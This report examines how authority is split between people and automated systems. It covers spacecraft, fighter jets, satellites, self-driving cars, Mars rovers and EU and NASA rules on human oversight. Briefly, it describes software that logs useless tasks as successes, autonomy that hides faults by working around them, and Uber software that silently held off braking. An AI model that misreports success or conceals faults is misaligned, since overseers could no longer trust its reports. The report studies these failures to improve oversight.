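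The ammonia loop took the longest to recover. Lowering its pressure had created about 18 litres of vapour, and some of the liquid in the stagnant pipes had cooled to around −30°C. If engineers refilled the loop too quickly, this liquid could freeze the water in a heat exchanger. The ice could then split the exchanger and cause the kind of leak that the alarm had falsely indicated. The established procedure would have taken more than ten days. Ungar and colleagues describe two calculations of how cold the metal would get. The results were quite different, but both were above freezing. The team then added ammonia in doses of up to 2.8 litres every four hours, and the loop was ready to restart four days after the alarm.

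| Action | Who started it | What it took to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Stop fans and close vents | Software | Restarting them, though some modules stayed unventilated overnight |
| Move the crew and close the hatch | Crew, from memory | Hours of analysis, then air samples |
| Shut down the ammonia loop and lower its pressure | Controllers | Four days of careful refilling |
| Vent the ammonia into space | Nobody | Not tried (Cristoforetti says it would have crippled the station "for a long time") |

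The act-first condition supports letting the software take the action that was easiest to undo while people kept control of those that were harder to undo. If losing the crew is a million times as bad as stopping the fans for a few hours, the software should stop the fans even if waiting has only a one-in-a-million chance of killing the crew. Depressurising the loop is much harder to justify based on one sensor, and controllers did it only after they had what looked like a second sign of a leak.

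The station's designers could not have given software an accurate value of p for this case. According to NASA's account, nobody had anticipated the computer failure, and engineers had not even considered it credible. But the crew could still wait safely while controllers worked out what had happened, because the early steps had little downside and could be reversed.

### Pulling up at the last moment

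A fighter pilot flying low may have only a second or two to avoid the ground, which is too little time for a control room to approve or veto an action. The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014, mainly to prevent pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground after misjudging a dive, losing their bearings or passing out in a tight turn. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to this kind of crash.

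Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes software that uses the aircraft's position and performance, along with a digital map of the terrain, to predict whether a crash is imminent. If so, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It acts only at the last instant, and the pilot can override it.

The late trigger makes the condition easy to meet. Ten seconds before a possible impact, a diving pilot is probably attacking a target and about to pull out, so p is low. C is high because an automatic pull-up could spoil the attack. A pilot who still hasn't pulled out at the last safe moment has probably misjudged the dive or lost consciousness. Waiting until then does no harm, and it gives the software better evidence and the pilot more time to act. A hazard like an air leak is different because each minute of waiting does harm.

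Pilots would switch off a ground-collision avoidance system that kept taking control unnecessarily, so the Air Force treated nuisance activations as a design problem from the start. Air Combat Command, which oversees its fighter units, specifies that the system should activate only when needed to prevent a collision with the ground.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because it is older. It also claims that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Both organisations helped develop the system, and counting a "save" requires judging what the pilot would otherwise have done. That judgement is fairly safe in at least one case, in which a student blacked out in a hard turn and the aircraft rolled upright and began to climb as he came round.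 Air Force Magazine describes the first save, which came split seconds before a pilot on a steep strafing run would have hit the ground.

These accounts omit how often the system has pulled up unnecessarily, so outsiders can't compare its false alarms with its saves. The military's continued investment suggests that pilots can tolerate the false alarms. Lockheed Martin expects the system to protect more than 3,200 F-35s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026 that the Navy would begin fitting it to two more types of aircraft.

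Garmin's Autoland, a slower civil counterpart, takes over a light aircraft when the pilot can't fly it, chooses an airport and lands. On 20 December 2025, a King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and Autoland switched itself on. The pilots put on their oxygen masks and decided to leave it running, according to BNT News' *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет*. The aircraft's owner said in SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* that they were ready to take over again if it malfunctioned. The aircraft landed safely near Denver.

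The system was technically wrong about the pilots, who could still fly. The mistake did little harm because they could cancel the automatic landing at any time during a descent of many minutes. This is an "act unless vetoed" arrangement with a long veto period. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports that as of October 2026, this was the only recorded real-world activation. One landing shows that the whole process can work outside a test, but it gives almost no information about how often it would fail.

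### Moving satellites out of the way

Satellite operators usually learn of a possible collision hours or days ahead, but the number of decisions makes it hard for people to approve each one. SpaceX's Starlink broadband satellites receive tracking data from the ground, then plan and carry out avoidance manoeuvres without individual human approval. SpaceX reported to the US Federal Communications Commission that the satellites made 144,404 manoeuvres between December 2024 and May 2025, and about 300,000 over the whole of 2025, or more than 800 a day. If each approval took five minutes, approving them all would take about 68 hours of work every day.

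The number is high partly because SpaceX acts on very small risks. Many operators move a satellite when the chance of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000, but Starlink's recent threshold is 1 in a million or lower. By the act-first condition, that threshold makes sense only if a collision is at least a million times as bad as a needless manoeuvre. It could well be, because a manoeuvre uses only a little propellant, while the 2009 collision between an Iridium communications satellite and a dead Russian one produced about 2,000 trackable fragments, many of which threatened other spacecraft for years.

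Nearly all of these manoeuvres are needless in the sense that no collision would have happened without them. If each had responded to a risk of exactly 1 in a million, all 300,000 would have prevented an expected 0.3 collisions. The true figure is higher because the threshold is a minimum, but nobody can identify a particular satellite that was saved. Auto GCAS has a dozen recognisable saves from far fewer activations. It is reasonable for the satellites to act at a very low risk and Auto GCAS only at a very high one, because a small change of orbit disturbs a satellite much less than a violent pull-up disturbs a pilot.

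Human approval has also failed in orbit. In September 2019, ESA had to move its Aeolus wind-measuring satellite away from a Starlink satellite after the estimated collision risk rose above 1 in 1,000. SpaceX said a bug in its paging system kept the operator on duty from seeing the updated estimate.

A satellite that moves by itself can endanger others nearby, because their operators have to predict where it will be. In December 2021, China complained to the United Nations that its space station had dodged Starlink satellites twice that year. It said that in the second case the Starlink satellite was manoeuvring continuously and nobody outside SpaceX knew how it would move. If two satellites both dodge, they could collide. An automatic system therefore has to send other operators its planned manoeuvres before it moves, even if it doesn't need their approval.

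### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, describes software that did not act in time or warn the person who was supposed to act.

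The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. It was roughly 110 metres from her and could have stopped in about 30 with firm braking. But the software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing, and it classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it repeatedly failed to detect that she was crossing the road.

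The software recognised that a collision was likely with 1.2 seconds left before impact, but it took no action for one second. Because the software often detected hazards that weren't there, Uber had programmed this delay, which it called action suppression, to keep the car from braking violently for no reason. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard, or the operator in the driver's seat could take over.

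The operator had no way of knowing that, because the software gave no warning during the delay. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact, as it began to slow the car gently. It was designed to brake hardest only when that could prevent a collision entirely, not when it could only make one less severe. The operator, who had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked after it. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles per hour.

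Uber's concern about false alarms was legitimate, since a car that brakes hard for a shadow may cause a crash behind it. But the delay was a poor solution, because the car held off braking without asking anyone for approval. By a rough calculation, braking hard as soon as the car detected the danger could have reduced the impact speed to around 20 miles per hour, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive. A warning at the same moment would have done less, because drivers often need more than a second to react.

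The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with that system on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their tendency to trust the automation. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. The design depended on that one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving and then react almost instantly without a prompt. Mackworth's clock-watching experiments had shown 70 years earlier that people do badly at this kind of task.

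After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even when it couldn't avoid a collision completely, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It told the NTSB that the revised software, given the same sensor data, would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking with more than four seconds left. Uber based this on its own simulation of a crash it already knew about. Braking that early would have left the car plenty of room to stop.

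## Who decides when the link to Earth is slow or lost?

Uber's test car had someone in the driver's seat who could have braked within seconds, but a radio signal from a spacecraft near Mars may take 22 minutes to reach Earth. In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd studied four possible routes for a 2039 mission. The one-way delay peaked at 21 to 22 minutes on all of them and ranged from 15 to 21 minutes while the crew was at Mars. Asking Earth a question and getting an answer would take at least twice as long.

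Some emergencies could become critical before Earth received the first sign of them. A leak, for example, could lower the pressure in a capsule like Orion to the evacuation level in under ten minutes. During the false ammonia alarm of 2015, controllers in Houston called the space station's crew within minutes, but at Mars the same call could have reached a crew more than 44 minutes after the alarm.

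Letting Earth veto an action doesn't avoid this problem, because the machine would have to announce its plan and then wait 44 minutes for a possible "stop". Slower hazards give controllers more time. In the earlier example of a hazard that does 50 units of harm a minute, acting first was better once the wait passed 76 minutes. A 44-minute round trip would therefore leave controllers about half an hour to study the evidence and decide.

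### Blackouts

About every 26 months, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and charged particles around it disrupt radio signals. How long this lasts depends on the radio. McBrayer and colleagues put the average outage at about three days for a link that fails when Mars appears within 1 degree of the Sun, and about 20 days for one that fails within 3 degrees. They expect every crewed Mars mission to have one disruption of two to three weeks.

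On the long-stay missions studied, the disruption came while the crew was at Mars. On the short-stay missions, it came about two months after the crew left, when satellites around Mars were also cut off and couldn't relay messages. A relay spacecraft far ahead of or behind Earth in its orbit could keep the link open, but would add about five minutes to the one-way delay.

Controllers stop sending commands to Mars rovers during these periods because, as JPL's *Mars in a Minute* explains, a partly received command could put a spacecraft in grave danger. Beforehand, they send the rovers simple to-do lists that include regular health checks. A crew can't stand down for two weeks in the same way.

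Shorter blackouts can be just as hard to handle. Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch* reports that Orion lost contact for roughly 40 minutes as it carried the Artemis II crew behind the Moon on 6 April 2026. Four days later, hot plasma around the capsule interrupted the link again as it returned to Earth. A rover that loses contact can usually stop and wait, but a capsule falling through the atmosphere has to keep steering.

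Mission planners can give authority to a crew near the robot, check the robot's plans on Earth before sending them, or decide in advance what the robot may do alone.

### Giving authority to a nearby crew

A crew orbiting Mars could exchange signals with a robot on the surface in a fraction of a second. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and ESA tested this arrangement in the METERON SUPVIS Justin experiment. Astronauts on the International Space Station stood in for the orbiting crew, and a humanoid robot in Germany, Rollin' Justin, maintained a mock Martian solar farm.

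In *Continued Advances in Supervised Autonomy User Interface Design for METERON SUPVIS Justin*, Schmaus, Leidner and colleagues describe how the robot, mission control and the astronaut divided the work. The robot listed the actions currently possible, using stored descriptions of each object and what the robot could do with it. Mission control filtered out commands that the task didn't need. The astronaut's tablet showed live video from the robot, with outlines drawn where the robot estimated each object to be. If an outline didn't match the object in the video, the astronaut could see that the robot needed recalibrating. Otherwise the astronaut tapped an object and chose a command, and the robot worked out the movements.

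On 25 August 2017, three astronauts had the robot survey the site, inspect equipment and operate switches. On 2 March 2018, a fourth astronaut repeated those tasks and then had the robot turn and clean solar panels, choosing some of the settings himself. The astronauts completed every scenario, including some they had not practised before their flight, without step-by-step instructions.

All four wanted a wider choice of commands. Higher-level ones would combine several steps, and lower-level ones, such as opening a hand, would help when the robot couldn't solve a problem alone. But low-level control needs a fast link. Schmaus and colleagues note that controlling a robot with a joystick that lets the operator feel the forces on the robot requires a stable link with a delay of less than a second. A crew in orbit could have such a link, but controllers on Earth could not.

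The experiment is good evidence that astronauts can direct a capable robot through routine work with little preparation, but weaker evidence about emergencies, because the team left anomaly investigation for a planned third session. Mission control also updated the astronauts' commands and hints as they worked, which it couldn't do in time for a crew at Mars. Software on the ship would have to make those updates, or somebody would have to prepare the filters before the mission.

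A nearby crew can also lose contact with a robot. In one plan that McBrayer and colleagues examined, two astronauts land on Mars while two stay in an orbit that takes five Martian days. The orbiting ship would have a line of sight to a northern landing site for nearly 8 hours at a time, with gaps averaging almost 17 hours. Relay satellites could fill some of the gaps, but without them the orbiting crew would be out of contact with a robot there about two-thirds of the time.

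An earlier experiment, in 2009, tested how a robot operates when the crew can't intervene. An astronaut on the station sent command files to a Canadian rover on Earth that was searching for hot or cold spots in imitation Martian terrain. Once the astronaut had sent a file, no one could stop the rover, so its software had to keep it safe. It completed six sequences in three hours.

### Checking the plan on Earth

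Human drivers normally plan a Mars rover's route by studying the terrain and marking waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, then transmit the route to the rover. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover instead followed routes that artificial intelligence had planned. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how JPL engineers used Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic, to plan them.

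The AI planned the drives on Earth. It used images and slope data from orbit to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a path with waypoints. Engineers then ran the drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before transmitting the commands. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

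JPL's summary says the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", but Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Where the route ran through a narrow corridor, ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, so the drivers divided that stretch more finely. This detail is probably reliable, because Anthropic has an interest in making Claude look good and the detail makes the model look less independent. The detail is also hard to reconcile with JPL's statement that the AI used the same imagery as human planners.

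A digital twin can catch a command that the rover's software would mishandle or a position that looks unsafe in the model, but it can't reveal soft sand that is missing from both the pictures and the model. The Spirit rover got stuck in sand in 2009 and never drove again, even though people had planned its route. Two successful drives are too few to show how often an AI-planned route would need correcting. The engineers estimate that the method will halve planning time.

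Approving the whole plan before it left Earth helped people oversee the rover. Between waypoints, its navigation software could still steer around obstacles. The delay did little harm because rocks rarely move in the time a signal takes to arrive, whereas a plan for fighting a fire would go out of date much faster.

### Authorising actions before contact is lost

With software called AEGIS, the mission team first approves a kind of target, and the software then picks a particular one on Mars. According to Eurasia Review, AEGIS chose rocks for Perseverance's SuperCam instrument in 2022 under science objectives the team had set. The team didn't need to approve each rock before the instrument examined it.

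AEGIS chooses actions that gather information, such as examining a particular rock. Driving is an operational action, and it makes sense to check it more strictly because a bad drive could end the mission, while examining a dull rock wastes some time and power.

Perseverance also has some authority over its timetable. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, explain that the ground team used to set the times of its activities. Since 5 October 2023, software called Onboard Planner has adjusted the timetable to suit conditions on Mars and how long each activity really takes. Chien (2026), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports that the planner had covered more than 700 Martian days by December 2025 and revised the schedule about 16 times a day. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports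 a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10%.

People still set the planner's limits. A presentation by JPL lists a minimum and maximum battery charge and a limit on the volume of new data, and distinguishes mandatory from optional activities. The planner can move an optional observation to save power, but it can't override the battery limit. The planner has a much longer record than the AI-planned drives, though that record mainly shows that the software handles routine variation well.

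More serious decisions need a more specific authorisation than "carry on unless someone objects". Eurasia Review suggests specifying where the machine may go, which kinds of action it may take, what reserves it must keep and which decisions need new approval. For example, a rover that loses track of its position could work out where it is and resume its route within the approved corridor, but it should not enter ground that nobody has assessed. Permission should also narrow or expire if the facts it was based on change.

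Narrow permissions can also lead to missed observations, because a short-lived event may be over before Earth can approve observing it. Designers can reduce that loss by approving kinds of observation in advance, along with the power and time each may use. Wang and colleagues add that a design has to specify who can cancel an action as well as who can approve it.

### Diagnosing a fault without Earth

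A design published by Lopez-Francos and colleagues in October 2026 relies on both a nearby crew and authority granted in advance. Their main scenario moves the 2015 ammonia alarm to a ship bound for Mars. A program called the orchestrator, which uses a language model, communicates with the crew and coordinates the investigation. It can't set the probability of a diagnosis, approve its own requests or carry out critical actions. Separate software and the crew handle those tasks.

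The scenario runs as follows:

1. The alarm triggers safing that people approved in advance, which isolates the ventilation. The orchestrator tells the crew to move to a safe area and confirm that everyone is clear.
2. It asks whether anyone noticed irritation, haze, droplets or unusual noise. The software stores the crew's original words as well as its interpretation of them.
3. Diagnostic software ranks three hypotheses: a real ammonia leak, a faulty reading and some other problem in the cooling system. If nobody noticed anything odd, a leak becomes less likely, but the module stays isolated because a leak would be so dangerous.
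4. The orchestrator proposes an action from a limited catalogue of ways to gather information, such as questioning the crew, retrieving data or sending a robot. A separate authority layer checks the request. In the team's demonstration, it rejected sending a person into the module.
5. A free-flying robot inspects the suspect heat exchanger with a camera, a thermal imager and an ammonia sensor. Its instructions include a time limit and conditions for stopping.
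6. The robot finds no ammonia, and other data point to a fault in the computer that relays the reading. The diagnostic software moves the faulty reading to the top of the list, and the orchestrator explains which evidence changed the order.
7. The crew approves a reset of that computer. A fixed program carries it out, and monitoring software confirms that the strange reading has gone.
8. The module stays closed until an independent measurement shows that the air is safe and the crew confirms the result.

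An example with invented figures shows why the last step matters. Suppose a robot has a 5% chance of finding no ammonia when it measures the air near a real leak.

| Hypothesis | Probability before inspection | Chance of finding no ammonia if true | Probability after finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real leak | 30% | 5% | 2% |
| Faulty reading | 60% | 98% | 84% |
| Other cooling problem | 10% | 98% | 14% |

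A faulty reading is now by far the most likely explanation, but a 2% chance of ammonia is still too high for the crew to go in without masks. If a second, independent measurement with the same error rates also found nothing, the chance of a leak would fall to about 0.1%. Repeating the test with the same sensor in the same place would help much less. Resetting the computer doesn't rule out a leak either, because a changed reading after a reset isn't a direct measurement of the air.

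### When nobody is aboard

A crew aboard must approve every consequential action except safing that people have already approved. If the vehicle is empty and there is no one to ask, the design allows only reversible actions that people authorised in advance and that stay within verified limits.

Lopez-Francos and colleagues' second scenario involves an unstable, overheating power connection at a lunar base. A robot photographs the connector and finds it partly unplugged and contaminated with Moon dust. A crew could isolate that part of the power system, reroute the power, let a robot attempt an approved repair or fix the connector themselves. If the base were empty, isolating the connection or rerouting power would probably qualify under the stricter rule, but a robot's attempt to clean and reseat the connector might not, because it could damage the part. Either way, the robot would then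 inspect the connector again, and the connection would stay isolated unless the voltage had settled and the temperature was falling.

This rule fits the act-first condition well, but whether an action is reversible can depend on how long it lasts. Switching off a heater for an hour may do no damage, but leaving it off through a two-week blackout could freeze a pipe. An authorisation should therefore limit how long a temporary measure may last and specify what happens after that.

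The team built a prototype and ran the ammonia scenario from start to finish. A small desktop robot talked to the crew, and a wheeled robot stood in for the free-flyer. The wheeled robot drove itself to a mock equipment rack and took a real photograph, but its ammonia reading and the spacecraft's telemetry were simulated. The run showed that the parts could work together and that the software could enforce the limits on its authority, but Lopez-Francos and colleagues acknowledge that it did not show that the design improves diagnoses or human performance. They plan to test the system with missing, delayed and conflicting evidence, and suggest measuring accuracy, workload and trust with crews in a simulated Mars habitat.

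### Faults nobody foresaw

People can authorise actions in advance only for situations they can imagine. *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration* (Wu and Vera, 2019) reports on a NASA meeting of 59 people from government, universities and industry. The discussions suggested that existing technology could solve only problems similar to earlier ones. People solved the rest with critical thinking, creativity and expert knowledge, much of which is in mission control. A long delay makes this human help less effective when an unfamiliar fault occurs, which is when it is most valuable.

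The 2015 alarm supports this objection, because engineers on the ground had to diagnose a computer failure that nobody had anticipated. The triage scenario includes a faulty reading among its three hypotheses, but its designers knew how the real alarm had turned out. If the true cause is missing from the list, the software could end up ranking explanations that are all wrong.

One reply is that software can be allowed to act without diagnosing the fault. It can stop the fans after any toxic-gas alarm, whatever the cause, so designers have to foresee the effects of stopping the fans but not every fault that might trigger the alarm. This worked in 2015, but it works less well if the vehicle has no safe state to wait in, as during re-entry, or if the fault makes the usual response dangerous.

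A crew can also keep authority over anything the rules don't cover, and Earth can still help with faults that develop over hours or days. Computers may also help with some of the hard cases Wu and Vera describe, the "unknown knowns", where the necessary information exists but nobody recognises the pattern or thinks to use it. Today's language models may be much better at finding a relevant page in an old manual than the tools available when their meeting took place in 2018. But Lopez-Francos and colleagues haven't yet tested their system on an unfamiliar fault, so it isn't clear whether this would work.

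These replies are fairly convincing for a crewed ship with time to investigate, but less so for an empty one. If an unforeseen fault required an irreversible repair, the rule for uncrewed periods would stop the machine from making it, and the vehicle might be lost. With broader authority, software that mistook a false alarm for a real fault could wreck a healthy vehicle. Nobody has measured how often either would happen. When real faults are rare and most alarms are false, the cautious rule seems the better starting point. A mission could still allow narrow exceptions, such as an irreversible action when two different kinds of sensor agree and waiting would almost certainly destroy the vehicle.

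### When contact returns

Restoring the link can be dangerous. The spacecraft may have moved, used fuel or shut down equipment while out of contact, so a command that was right when someone sent it may be wrong when it arrives. For example, an instruction to restart a fan could reach a module where the software has since detected smoke. Eurasia Review notes that the Bundle Protocol, a set of rules for sending data over slow and broken links, lets messages expire, but a message that arrives before it expires may still be wrong for the spacecraft's current condition.

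Ground controllers should therefore compare their records with the spacecraft's before any consequential new command takes effect. The records need to match on which commands the spacecraft carried out or rejected, which permissions have expired and how its equipment is set up. At Mars this comparison could take another 44 minutes. Controllers could avoid some of that wait by attaching conditions to a command, such as "restart the fan only if no smoke alarm has sounded since noon".

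People then have to review what the machine did. JPL reduces this to finding out what state the spacecraft is in, what happened aboard and why the software made its decisions. A tone like Deep Space 1's can tell operators that they need to make contact, but answering these questions takes a much fuller record:

| What to record | What reviewers can check |
|---|---|
| Commands received, with times and outcomes | Whether an old command conflicts with a later action |
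| The permission used for each action, and the software version | Whether the machine stayed within its authority |
| Sensor readings, with their time, place and quality | Whether the evidence was recent and reliable |
| The hypotheses considered and each change in their ranking | Why the software preferred one explanation |
| Power, fuel and equipment settings before and after each action | What the action used up or changed |
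| The result of each task, and whether it achieved its purpose | Whether a task "succeeded" without being useful |

The last row matters because a machine can follow its instructions perfectly and achieve nothing. *Downlink Analysis of Onboard Decisions and Execution Anomalies* (Bhamidipati, Rossi and Castano, 2024) gives the example of a shaking spacecraft that takes three blurry pictures. The software records the task as a success because the camera did everything it was told to do, but the pictures are useless to scientists. The paper's format therefore records separately whether the task was carried out and whether it achieved its purpose.

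Autonomy can also hide a fault by working around it, a problem Castano and colleagues raised in their Neptune study. If a camera resets itself and the planner reschedules the missed pictures, the day's results may look fine while the camera is getting worse. The record should include the reset even if the spacecraft recovers.

Lopez-Francos and colleagues' system records requests, authority checks, explanations and the crew's approvals in a log that software can add to but not rewrite. It also keeps the robot's original photographs separate from the language model's descriptions of them, so a reviewer can check the descriptions for errors.

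Reading such a log takes time, and Bhamidipati and colleagues offer a way to find the parts that deserve attention. Operators simulate the mission many times beforehand, then compare the real log with the simulated ones. The comparison uses a method from speech recognition that can match the same words spoken at different speeds, so a task does not automatically count as abnormal because it starts late. The software calculates one similarity score for the tasks and another for measurements such as battery charge, and combines them to reduce false alarms.

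The team tried this only on simulated flights past Neptune and Triton, using one simulated run in place of the real mission. The method also depends on the simulations covering the possible outcomes well enough, although the team acknowledges that nobody can anticipate them all. A low score could therefore result from a fault or from a sensible response to something nobody had simulated, and operators would have to check the log to find out which.

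## What do laws and standards require of supervisors and machines?

Laws and standards restrict how engineers divide authority between people and robots. Two European Union laws cover human supervision of machines, NASA has rules for spacecraft that carry people, and chemical plants and refineries follow standards for alarms. Both EU laws are in force, but as of December 2026 neither obliges robot makers to provide the supervision described below. The relevant parts start to apply between January 2027 and August 2028.

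### The supervisory function in EU machinery law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, manufacturers follow a 2006 directive, which has no equivalent to the regulation's rule on supervising autonomous machines. Dealers may keep selling machines that manufacturers lawfully placed on the market under the directive before that date.

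The new rule covers autonomous mobile machinery, which performs its own essential safety functions in its working area without constant human involvement. A robot that patrols a chemical plant would count. Robotaxis would not, because the regulation excludes motor vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle-approval law. The person who oversees the machine is the "supervisor". (The regulation uses "operator" much more broadly, for anyone who installs, cleans or repairs a machine as well as anyone who runs it.)

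Such a machine must, "where relevant", have a supervisory function, a device that lets the supervisor receive information and send limited orders from a distance. It must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating and moving and whether its position is safe. It must also alert the supervisor to any present or impending situation that is unforeseen or dangerous and needs intervention.

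The supervisor may use the supervisory function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These commands may work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are working. If the supervisory function is off, the machine must not be able to run.

The Machinery Regulation describes this surveillance as "non permanent", so the supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time. The device must be on, but no provision sets how quickly anyone must respond to it. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself when it carries out a supervisor's order, so a mistaken "start" should not cause it to hit a person.

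The short list of commands creates a problem for inspection robots. A supervisor who receives a picture of a suspicious pipe can't use the supervisory function to send the robot back for another look. The designer would have to build the second look into the robot's own task or add a separate remote-control mode, which has its own rules. Read literally, the visibility condition also covers the stop command, so a supervisor whose camera feed failed couldn't stop the robot remotely. The drafters can hardly have intended that, and a well-designed robot would stop itself when the feed failed.

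Other provisions deal with workload. Designers must reduce stress and fatigue as far as possible, and must consider avoiding long periods of concentrated monitoring and a work pace set by the machine. They must not overload the person in control with information. These rules fit the evidence on vigilance and queues, but they contain no numerical limits that an inspector could check.

### Human oversight in the AI Act

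Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to match the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting. As appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
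- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The second item is probably the weakest, since clinicians in the earlier X-ray research followed wrong advice despite a warning. The power to disregard a report is also less useful if the supervisor has no independent evidence to check it against.

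A stop button protects people from harm caused by the machine, but not from other dangers. If a supervisor stops a robot beside a leaking pipe, the pipe keeps leaking. For a drone or a moving vehicle, designers also have to work out what a safe state is, because cutting the power could cause a crash.

### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026. It changed when Article 14 applies and which machines the article covers, but not the article's wording.

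| Kind of high-risk AI system | Original start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in gas supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery that counts as high-risk under machinery law | 2 August 2027 | Article 14 no longer applies directly |

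For machinery, the European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the AI Act, including Article 14, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The aim was to avoid overlapping rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

Some robots may still fall under the first row. A robot that looks for leaks in a public gas network could count as a safety component in gas supply, and Article 14 would then apply to it from December 2027. An identical robot in a chemical plant would probably be subject only to the machinery rules.

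Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the change for leaving a gap until 2028. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record to help the driver or a safety representative find out why.

The criticism is partly right. The Machinery Regulation has no provision on automation bias or the quality of training data, but it does cover some AI. From January 2027, machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must stay within their defined task and space. They must also record data on safety-related decisions made by software and keep it for a year. The forklift might therefore have a record after all, but the regulation gives only national authorities, not the driver, a right to see it. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a neural network that stops learning before the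 manufacturer sells the machine.

### NASA's human-rating requirements

NASA certifies a spacecraft as safe for people through a process called human-rating. The 2017 version of the requirements, NPR 8705.2C, covers crewed systems that NASA develops or uses, except the International Space Station, which NASA certifies under older rules. It applies to robots only indirectly, when a robot is part of a crewed vehicle or could endanger its crew.

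The crew must be able to monitor, operate and control the vehicle wherever necessary to carry out the mission, prevent a catastrophe or avoid an abort. People elsewhere, such as controllers on Earth, must have similar remote control for the same purposes. The crew must also be able to override high-level automation, including an automatic abort, as long as switching to manual control would not cause a catastrophe.

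That exception matters because a pilot who takes over halfway through a rapid automatic manoeuvre may be worse off than one who lets it finish. Article 14 has no explicit exception of this kind, but its requirement for a safe state leads to a similar result.

NASA also requires the spacecraft to monitor the rocket during launch and start an abort by itself if it detects an impending catastrophic failure. This is the act-first arrangement described earlier, applied to a hazard that may leave the crew only seconds to respond. Throughout a mission, the vehicle must detect faults in critical systems and alert the crew to them. It must also be possible to isolate or recover from any fault that could cause a catastrophe.

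The requirement to isolate or recover covers only faults that engineers identified during development. It would not have covered the computer failure behind the false ammonia alarm of 2015, because nobody had considered that failure credible. NASA also requires designs in which no single inadvertent action by a person can cause a catastrophe. This rule is useful for any system with a veto, because a tired operator may press the wrong button.

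NASA requires a crewed vehicle to perform life-critical functions autonomously, which in this document means without help from Earth. The vehicle doesn't need software that acts without a person, so a crew member closing a valve by hand meets the requirement. NASA lets the design team decide whether to automate a function, but the team must justify its decision with a safety analysis.

### Industrial alarm standards

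A refinery control-room operator faces a problem much like that of someone supervising robots. Two closely related standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, address it. The International Society of Automation published ISA-18.2 in 2009 and revised it in 2016. IEC 62682 is an international standard from 2014, with a second edition in 2022. Companies follow these standards voluntarily unless a regulator or contract requires them to.

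Both define an alarm as a sound or visual signal that tells the operator about an equipment malfunction, a process deviation or an abnormal condition that requires a timely response. A message that needs no response is therefore not an alarm. It may be useful, but it belongs on a separate display. If the operator could not respond in time to prevent the harm, the plant needs automatic protection instead of an alarm.

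A company therefore has to review each proposed alarm and record its likely cause, the required response, what happens if nobody responds and how long the operator has to respond. Priority depends on how serious the consequences are and how little time there is to prevent them. For a system with three priority levels, the standards suggest making about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, so that high-priority alarms stand out.

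This is close to the urgency order described earlier, which ignores handling time. A robot control room could use the standards' priorities to decide what may interrupt a person, then use handling time to order the rest.

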